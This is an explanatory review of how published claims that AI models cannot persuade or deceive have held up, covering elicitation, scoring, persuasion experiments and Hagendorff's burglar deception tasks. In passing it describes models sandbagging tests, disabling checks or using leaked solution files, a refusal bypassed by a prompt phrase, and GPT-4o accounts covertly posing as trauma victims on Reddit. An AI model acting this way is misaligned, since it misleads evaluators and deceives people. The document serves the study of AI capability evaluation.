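# How Past Claims That AI Models Cannot Yet Do Something Have Aged

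## What does it mean to say that a model cannot do something?

A negative capability claim is a published statement, based on a test, that an AI model or a class of models cannot do something, or does it worse than a stated baseline. Researchers have made such claims about skills such as persuading people, deceiving them, playing strategy games and finishing long tasks on a computer. A forecaster may use one to estimate how far off a skill is. A developer may use one to argue that a model is safe because tests show it lacks the skill needed to cause a given harm (an inability argument). *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists this as one of the two premises often used in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

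### From output to score

Most of these claims concern large language models. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, given the text so far. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model writes by repeatedly picking a likely token and adding it to the text. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024) ties the word "large" to the amount of training text and suggests a threshold of a billion tokens for English. The prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model.

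On its own, a model only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in software that composes the prompts, runs tools such as a web browser, keeps notes and returns the results to the model in a loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness; it is also commonly called scaffolding. A harness lets a model attempt agentic tasks, in which it takes many actions in a software environment to reach a goal. It also makes it less clear what "model" refers to in a claim that a model cannot do something. For example, the paper recounts that language models failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi until researchers added explicit reasoning and verification steps, after which their play became reasonable. Whether "the model" could play Hanabi depends on whether those steps count as part of it.

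A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for independent testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), describes the steps from item to score. The tester decides what to measure, chooses items, puts each into a prompt, sets how much the model may reason before it answers, collects the outputs and grades them. For multiple-choice items, a program compares each answer with a key. Free-form answers need a grading rubric, which a second language model often applies. The guidance recommends checking that model's grades against human grades on a sample.

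If the model attempts each item several times, the tester must also choose how to combine the results. One option is to average them. Another, called pass@k, counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each item on each independent attempt, its average score will be about 10% and its pass@10 score about 65%. A paper could report either number as its main result from the same outputs.

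A score also needs a human baseline, which is the score that people get on the same items. Without one, as NAAIMES points out, it is hard to say whether 10% is strong or poor. The comparison is fair only if people and models are tested under similar conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case in which Lakretz and colleagues found people better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Lampinen put a few worked examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

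### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and it answers "two". An observer might report any of three things:

- This model failed this test.
- Today's models cannot count the letters in a word.
- Models of this kind never could.

The first claim needs only a record of the model version, prompt, settings and output. One wrong answer is enough to make it true, and it stays true whatever happens later.

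The second claim covers every current model and every sensible way of asking. To support it, a tester has to try several of the best available models (frontier models) on many words, with different prompts, with and without room to reason, and with whatever tools a real user would have. Even then, the claim applies only to the time it was made, because "today's models" will mean different models in six months.

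No number of test results can support the third without an argument about how the models work. In letter counting, a model may receive "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as single letters. This is not enough to show that the model cannot count the letters, because it can learn spellings from its training text, write the word out letter by letter before counting, or run a line of code. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the same fact to argue for a much weaker conclusion, that the failure resembles a limit of perception and does not support strong inferences about the model's capacity to reason.

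Proofs of the third kind exist, but they are narrower than they sound. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer that must answer in a single pass cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of dependent steps. But each token the model writes before its answer adds to what it can compute, so the theorem does not cover a model that uses chain-of-thought, the practice of writing out intermediate steps first. The proof remains correct, but it gives no reason to expect transformers to fail at multi-step reasoning when they can write out the steps.

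Writers easily confuse one kind of claim with another. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives examples of papers that cite an old model's failures as limits of current models, and of papers that treat an argument about the nature of meaning as a finding about how models perform.

### Why a success outweighs a failure

A model can do X if there is at least one way to get it to do X, so a single genuine success is enough to show that it can. The claim that it cannot do X is true only if no such way exists, which no finite list of failures can prove. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the system's best performance. Drawing out that performance, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training, is called elicitation.

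The best-known version of the point is a tweet of 17 July 2020 by the writer Gwern Branwen (2020), addressed to users of OpenAI's model GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means drawing outputs from the model. Gwern added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 seemed to fail, some other prompt and settings eventually worked, so "the failure was mine." This was one user's experience, not a controlled count, but it soon gained support. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) notes that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting could raise its performance significantly. The paper calls such unnoticed ability a capability overhang.

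In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the way it shows on a particular occasion. Developmental psychologists often rely on this distinction. A child can fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs merely because she did not follow the wording of the question. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applied the distinction to machines. Millière and Rathkopf define the two terms without assuming anything about minds. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

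Testers can directly measure the gap between the information a language model holds and how well it uses that information when prompted. To test a model's grasp of English grammar, a tester can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, 1 or 2. The tester can also check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. Millière and Rathkopf report that the second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the separate skill of judging grammar explicitly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) concludes that a model may hold the relevant information and still fail to use it when a prompt asks for it. These extra demands probably affect some models more than others. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that they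 hurt weaker models more, just as they hurt younger children more. If so, when a stronger model passes a test that a weaker one failed, part of the improvement may come from handling the test format better.

Models also fail because they misread instructions, break the required answer format or quietly refuse. NAAIMES warns that the company hosting a model may be running a degraded copy of it. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that recognizes a test might underperform on purpose.

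Successes can mislead as well, so the asymmetry has limits. A model may have seen the test in training, and most developers neither track nor disclose this kind of contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The model may also have found a solution file left in the test environment, or disabled the check it was supposed to pass. "Can" also has more than one sense. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A single genuine success does not show reliability, but it does refute the claim that the thing cannot happen, which is the claim that matters for some harms.

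The harder worry is that any failure could be excused by claiming that the model has the underlying competence. A dispute over analogies illustrates the problem. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw performance drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf find the reply plausible. It is a legitimate reply because it can be tested by giving the model the tool and seeing whether its score recovers. *Deflating Deflationism* requires the alternative explanation to be better than the hypothesis that the ability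 is missing, which is about the right standard. Failures that persist through several such tests are real evidence of inability, though not proof.

### What zero successes rule out

Even a faultless test can miss an ability that a model shows only some of the time. Suppose a model fails all 20 of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.14. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out only success rates above about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit, here 15%. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 attempts without a success.

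Low success rates matter because people can try again. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The same model has roughly a two-in-three chance of failing every attempt in the 20-attempt test. A paper could therefore honestly report zero successes for a model that would probably work for a user who kept trying.

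The assumption that attempts are independent often fails. If "2%" is an average over fifty tasks, and the model always solves one and never solves the others, retrying the other forty-nine doesn't help. Retrying also requires that someone can recognize a success and that failures do little harm. Both conditions usually hold for code, which either passes its checks or fails them. They hold much less well for deception, because a liar who is caught seldom gets many more attempts. The chance of at least one success is therefore often the relevant number for claims about software tasks, while the first attempt usually matters more for claims about deceiving or persuading a particular person.

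### Verdicts and causes

Four verdicts distinguish the ways a claim can fail. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to a hypothetical claim that models cannot count the letters in a word.

| Verdict | When it applies | In the letter-counting case |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned | A later result on the same or a harder test crosses the line the claim said models could not cross | A newer model counts correctly on the original list of words |
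| Qualified | The claim still holds under its original conditions but fails under other reasonable ones | The model miscounts when it answers at once and counts correctly when it first spells out the word |
| Standing | No published result has contradicted the claim by December 2026 | Nobody has published a correct count |
| Faulty from the start | The failures came from the test or its grading and not from the model | The answer key was wrong |

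An overturned claim may have been true when it was published. A claim may be rated "standing" only because nobody has repeated the test, or because the test has no clear threshold for success, which makes a claim like "models struggle with negotiation" nearly impossible to overturn. Whether a claim is overturned or only qualified depends on its wording. If better scaffolding lets an old model do the task, a claim about the model alone is qualified, while a claim that no system built on such models could do the task is overturned.

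A test result can change for five reasons: a new model, post-training aimed at the skill, scaffolding, prompting, or a repaired test. Post-training is further training that shapes a model's behavior or strengthens a skill after the model has learned from its main body of text. Prompting, scaffolding and repairs to the test are fairly easy to identify as causes, because a tester can hold the model fixed and change one thing. With new scaffolding, GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of a set of software flaws to 71% on a single attempt, in a comparison that Barnett and Thiergart cite.

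Crediting a gain to scale, meaning the size of a model and the amount of computation and data behind it, is much harder. A clean test would compare two models that differ only in scale, or one model before and after a round of post-training. Rogers and Luccioni accept that larger models tend to do better even with the same design and data, but they observe that many of the best-known models grew in size and in training data at once, so nobody knows which contributed more. With reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, a gain could also come from post-training on worked solutions and on problems with checkable answers, or from letting the model write at length before it replies. Outsiders cannot run the comparison that would separate these causes in a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights and the details of training private. "New model" is then usually the most specific cause that the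 evidence supports. Targeted post-training can be named as the cause only where someone has reported training for the skill, or has tested the same model with and without that training.

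## What became of the claims that models are weak persuaders?

Testers measure persuasion by its effect on people, since there is no answer key to score against. Participants read a message or hold a conversation that argues for one side of an issue, then rate how much they agree with that side. A control group gives the same rating without seeing the argument. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, an effect of 5 points means that the argument moved the average rating 5 points toward the side it favored. This can happen because everyone shifted a little or because a few people changed their minds.

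Based on tests of this kind, researchers claimed between 2021 and 2025 that messages written by larger models would be barely more persuasive, that chatbots persuade no better than campaign ads, and that they persuade no better than people.

### A ceiling for written messages

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested how much a language model's size affects its persuasiveness. They had 24 models write 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on 10 US policy issues. In an experiment with 25,982 American adults, some participants read one of these messages, some read a message by a human researcher, and some read nothing. The team fine-tuned all the downloadable models on the same set of instructions so that differences in training would not affect the comparison. They then added two frontier models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and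 Claude 3 Opus.

A model of average size, about 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), moved readers by 5.8 points. For a model with N billion parameters, the fitted effect was roughly 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N/37.9). Each doubling of size adds about 0.9 points, whether that means adding 7 billion parameters or 300 billion. Two models with only 7 billion and 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

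A logarithmic curve keeps rising, however slowly, so it doesn't imply a ceiling. The argument for an "imminent ceiling" came from a further analysis that the team had not registered in advance. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. This score was the only feature that reliably predicted persuasiveness; length, readability and emotional or moral language did not. Once they adjusted for it, model size no longer had a significant effect. The frontier models already had perfect scores, so there seemed to be nothing left for size to improve. But a measure on which the best models all get full marks can't show how else they might differ or how later models might improve.

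Hackenburg and colleagues said their claim covered only single, static messages from models they had not tried to train or optimize for persuasion. They put the ceiling at about 12 points and said it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

A year later, an overlapping team tested much of what the 2024 experiment had left out. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and most of them discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The experiments measured the effect of each method of making a model more persuasive.

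| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| Ten times the computation in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most promising reply at each turn | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
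| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the gap between them to the developer's post-training. The gap was larger than the 3.2 points they projected for a hundredfold increase in computation. The reply-picking method is also a kind of post-training. The team trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the user, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, the same as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Fine-tuning models to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect. With the best combination of model, prompt, training and personalization, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who were initially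 opposed.

The 2024 claim apparently still holds as a claim about size and static messages. The closest thing to a retest comes from the 2025 experiments, in which some participants only read a message. Based on the published percentages, these messages moved readers by about 7.2 points when GPT-4o wrote them and about 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, even though GPT-4.5 probably took several times as much computation to train. The two figures come from different experiments, but they give no sign that the newer model writes better messages. Neither is strictly comparable with the American results of 2024, where the fitted line gives about 8.4 points for a model of 300 billion parameters. Size also did not clearly help in conversation among models post-trained by their commercial developers. For these models, the estimated gain from ten times the computation was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2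 to 1.9.

The verdict is "qualified". The claim holds under its original conditions, but the evidence is limited, and only a test of single messages from the 2026 models would show whether it still holds. Anyone who read it in June 2024 as a forecast that AI persuasion had nearly peaked was wrong within 13 months, because conversation, prompting and post-training all made models more persuasive without making them larger.

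### Chatbots against campaign ads

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots moved no more voters than ads did, a comparison that matters to campaigns deciding how to spend their money. The first experiment, with 5,198 participants, concerned college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining his support for the policy. The team chose the video because it had worked well in earlier research. On a five-point scale of agreement, the chatbot's effect was 0.36 and the video's was 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

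A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The ads did slightly better than the chatbot on the five-point scale, by 0.06 points, and matched it on the share of participants who supported the policy. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet offer much more potential for mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this might change as models improved.

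*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. In August 2025, only three months after the earlier paper, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a short video. All four models in that round beat the video: Claude Sonnet 4 gained 22.4 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash 20.9, GPT-4.1 19.0 and Grok 4 18.8. A second round in November, with no human comparison, put Claude Sonnet 4.5 first at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The two rounds aren't comparable because in November the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view.

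The evidence on the other issue, the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault replaced the human ad with a blank page. The team instead used the ad's effect from the 2025 study, reweighted to match the new participants. This gave the ad an effect of 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Without the reweighting, the ad's effect was 9.7 points, still below the chatbots' 13.6. The study's direct evidence that chatbots beat ads therefore comes from only one issue.

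Comparing a conversation with a 30-second video is fair for a campaign's purposes, because the campaign would otherwise buy an ad. But it is a poor test of who argues better, since the conversation is interactive and takes several times as long. In the British experiments, just switching from a written message to a conversation raised a model's effect by 41% to 52%. The chatbots' lead over the immigration video was about 50%, so it is quite possible that a short message from the same models would only have tied with the video.

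This doesn't make the 2025 claim right, because the study behind it also tested conversations and found no advantage for them, even over short ads. But it is unclear why the result changed. Chen and colleagues credit the general progress of the models, but the prompts changed too. In 2025 the team drew on training materials for door-to-door canvassers and told the chatbots to listen actively, show vulnerability and build rapport. The chatbots wrote a median of 258 to 281 words per conversation. In 2026 the team told them either simply to persuade or to use information, and the median rose to 614 words in August and 757 in November. The 2025 instructions probably made the models less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, a prompt based on deep canvassing, a style of conversation that relies on listening and personal stories, did significantly worse than just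 telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The 2026 study did not rerun Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the new prompts, which would have helped show how much of the change was due to them.

The claim that chatbots persuade no better than ads was therefore overturned ten months after publication, though the newer model is probably only part of the reason. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, summarize further evidence against the claim from a separate study in *Nature*, in which about six minutes with a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. That effect was larger than those of typical video ads, though the ad figures came from earlier experiments on other people.

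### People in the same chat window

Comparing persuasive skill requires giving the person and the model the same task. Until recently, models did no better than people in such comparisons. An automated debating system described in 2021 could not match professional debaters. A 2023 meta-analysis found AI and human communicators about equally persuasive on average, and in 2024 Anthropic found Claude 3 roughly as persuasive as human writers.

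By far the most thorough test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), first released in June. It covers four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, participants rated one of 10 British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all used the information-based prompt that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

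The researchers made the human side progressively stronger. They ran a four-round tournament to find talented amateurs, hired canvassers at £140 an hour, and recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best persuaders in each expert group could win up to £1,000. The debaters also voted on which positions everyone would argue.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
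|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues seven days ahead; typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

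The figure for the coached debaters is relative to only the AI conversations in the same experiment, while the other figures are relative to a pooled estimate for the AI. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments exceeded the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

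The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's views, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been due to chance.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. With the restrictions, the AI's lead fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders,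 the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects, and the link with factual claims is a correlation. Still, the best available explanation for the AI's advantage is that it says much more in the same time.

This doesn't seem like a good reason to discount the result, since no real user would slow a chatbot down to human speed. But it may explain why earlier tests found no advantage for either side. The chatbots in the 2025 comparison with ads wrote a little over 50 words per turn, almost exactly as many as the slowed-down AI. Their instructions to chat like a canvasser may have accidentally limited them to the same length.

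The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, and the AI was Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. This is the study's most striking result and also the easiest to oversell, because participants were giving away part of an unexpected pound, not signing up for a monthly donation, and the canvassers were typing instead of talking to people on their doorsteps.

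The effects also faded. In September 2026 the team contacted participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, persuasion had no detectable effect on a new £1 decision about four and a half months later.

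The evidence so far suggests that AI is no less persuasive when people know they are talking to one. In the 2025 tuition experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot present itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and the effects were practically identical. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine.

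The claim that models persuade no better than people is now false for text conversations between strangers, where models outperform even very good human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, video or face-to-face conversation, or persuaders whom the listener already knew and trusted. Their interface also blocked pasting and kept people from typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed the human persuaders more than ordinary messaging would.

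### How a review could still find no difference

In December 2025, two months after those experiments began, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reported no significant overall difference between models and people. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

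The meta-analysis used old inputs, though its calculation may be sound. The search for studies ended on 22 May 2025, and the newest model in the sample was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Two came from the 2025 campaign-ad study and supplied 8,411 of the 17,422 participants. A study's weight in this kind of average isn't directly proportional to its number of participants, but citing both the ad study and the meta-analysis as evidence of parity partly counts the same result twice.

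The results behind the average also varied a lot. About 76% of the variation between the comparisons reflected real differences rather than chance. One of the seven studies had already found Claude 3.5 Sonnet more persuasive than people with a cash incentive, in conversations about quiz answers. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, format and subject. When they included all three in one analysis, conversations did much better than single messages, which fits the later experiments. But the same analysis also rated GPT-3 models above GPT-4 models, so it probably fits noise, which they warn might happen with so few studies. "No consistent difference" was a fair summary of the published experiments but a poor guide to what the models available in December 2025 could do.

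### Personalization and facts

Some of the more modest findings about AI persuasion have lasted better. Perhaps the most surprising is that models become only slightly more persuasive when they have information about the person they are talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues tried putting people's initial opinions and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuning models on personal data, and training the reply-picking model on that data. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than one point. This claim still stands, but it is disputed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and suggests that different definitions of personalization may explain the conflict. Hackenburg's experiments also used only a few survey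 answers, much less than a chatbot could learn about someone over months of use.

The findings on whether facts make models more persuasive are harder to reconcile. In the British experiments, an information-based prompt worked best, beating a basic one by 2.3 points. Chen and colleagues used the identical prompt in their 2026 study and found no overall benefit. It helped the Claude and Grok models by no more than about 3 points and made the GPT models much less persuasive. GPT-5 shifted attitudes by 11.0 points with the information prompt and 20.4 with a plain request to persuade. When the team had another model rate each conversation, attitude change was strongly associated with urging the participant to take a concrete action, but had almost no association with citing sources and numbers.

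Part of the conflict may come from what each team measured. The British team counted checkable claims and compared averages between groups of conversations. The American team rated how prominently a conversation used named sources and figures, and compared individual conversations. A conversation could contain many claims but few citations. Neither team randomly assigned the number of facts, and a chatbot might urge action mainly when someone already seems to be changing their mind. Whatever the explanation, a tester who had used only the prompt that earlier research recommended would have reported about half of GPT-5's measured effect.

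A model that makes more claims is not necessarily more accurate. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under the information prompt and 78% under other prompts. However, false claims did not seem to be what made models persuasive. Telling a large Llama model to use made-up information made it less accurate but not more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

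Results from one setting also may not carry over to another. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, on public policy, finance and health. The comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. The results differed significantly between countries and between topics, and how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Almost all the other experiments described here were about politics and used participants in Britain or America.

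### Outside the laboratory

Models have beaten world-champion debaters, but there is little sign of this ability in public life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reviews much of the same experimental evidence and accepts it, but concludes that the ability has not carried over to the real world. He argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can get these models, so if they were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, we should see their effects.

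A month earlier, Linch (2026) had reached a similar view in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought. Linch's best guess is that AI persuasion, broadly defined, falls between the level of a median person and a median professional. Linch considers the experiments contrived and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects. But this very broad definition includes building relationships, capturing attention, spreading ideologies and deceiving people. A 14-minute chat about policy tests none of these, so a model could easily be better than a professional at the chat and worse at the rest.

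The usual explanation for the gap is that experimenters pay people to sit through the conversation, and campaigns mostly can't. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Chen and colleagues had included the cost of reaching voters in their 2025 analysis. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods, but judged that traditional methods were much easier to expand. So chatbots could be cheaper even when they were no more persuasive, and still have little overall effect.

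A large persuasive effect can become tiny across an electorate if few people have the conversation and the effect fades. If a campaign got one voter in fifty to have the kind of conversation that moved participants 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by about a quarter of a point. If the effect then faded as it did in the follow-up, only about 0.04 points would remain ten months later, which no poll could detect. The absence of visible effects is therefore good evidence against AI persuasion on a huge scale, but rather weak evidence about how persuasive a model is once someone is listening.

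One field experiment points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. According to Linch, the accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated arguments written for the same kind of debate, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counselor, among others. This made the study unethical but also, as Linch observes, closer to what a malicious user would do. The two percentiles measure different things, since raters' opinions of an argument are a poor guide to whether it changes minds. But the field result fits the explanation based on attention, because people on that forum have already agreed to listen.

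Other replies to the skeptics are more speculative. Covert campaigns are designed to go unnoticed, and experiments may underestimate what models can do because ethics boards don't let researchers lie to participants or exploit them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and influence operations have begun using AI for two-way text conversations, so large-scale effects may not have had time to appear. They also list reasons to doubt that these effects will come, including platforms' identity checks and the difficulty of getting people to spend 14 minutes on a political argument.

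The claim that AI persuasion has had no large effect outside experiments still stands as of December 2026. It is also hard to disprove, because nobody has said how large an effect would count or where to measure it. A better test would randomly assign real voters or donors to be contacted by a chatbot or a human canvasser, then check months later what all of them believed or did, including those who ignored the message.

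## What became of the claims that models cannot deceive?

Deception, unlike persuasion, always involves a false belief. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) uses a definition from philosophy and research on animals, in which one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes a false belief and benefits from it. Nobody can observe a language model's intentions, if it has any, so Hagendorff checks only whether its outputs follow the pattern such an intention would produce. Ordinary factual errors don't count, because they mislead people without consistently benefiting the model.

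The ability to deceive is different from the tendency to do it. To measure ability, a tester gives the model a goal that it can reach only by deceiving someone. To measure tendency, the tester makes deception possible but optional and counts how often the model deceives. A model may lie well on request but never otherwise, and if it never lies, the reason may be that it is bad at lying.

### The burglar task

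Hagendorff's best-known test puts the model in a house with a burglar. One room holds a cheap item and another a very expensive one, and the model is told which is which but the burglar is not. The burglar asks where the expensive item is, and the model, whose goal is to prevent the theft, has to point to a room. In a second version, the model labels one of two boxes "expensive item" before the burglar arrives. In July 2023 Hagendorff gave ten models 120 variants of each version, with the two options in both orders. Guessing would score 50%.

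GPT-2 XL gave deceptive answers 50% of the time on average, and a late version of GPT-3 did so 63% of the time. Hagendorff described both as performing at chance and took this as proof that they could not understand deception, but 63% over hundreds of items is better than guessing usually achieves. GPT-4 scored 98% on the room version and 100% on the box version. ChatGPT did nearly as well, but it tended to refuse in the room version, so Hagendorff had to add a phrase to the prompt to get around the refusals. A tester who counted those refusals as failures would have wrongly reported that ChatGPT could not do the task.

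In the harder, "second-order" tasks, a friend warns the model that the burglar expects a trick. The model should now point to the room that holds the expensive item, because the burglar will go to the other one.

| Model | First-order (rooms / boxes) | Second-order (rooms / boxes) | Second-order, reasoning step by step (rooms / boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90% / 98% | 6% / 3% | 3% / 4% |
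| GPT-4 | 98% / 100% | 12% / 62% | 70% / 73% |

Scores as low as 3% or 12% can't come from guessing. The models were consistently giving the answer to the easier task, as if the friend had said nothing. A model that always told the truth would score 0% on the first-order tasks and 100% on the second-order ones, so a high second-order score is evidence of skill only in a model that also passes the first-order tasks.

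Hagendorff wrote that none of the models could reliably handle second-order deception, but he qualified this in the same paper. When he asked GPT-4 to think step by step about what everyone involved intended, believed and knew, its score on the task with the rooms rose from 12% to 70%, while ChatGPT did not improve. Chain-of-thought prompting seems to have helped only the model already strong enough to use it, and even GPT-4 still sometimes got the items' locations wrong.

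The cause of the change between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is unknown. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) list larger models, memorization from larger datasets and newer training methods as possible causes, but no published comparison separates their effects.

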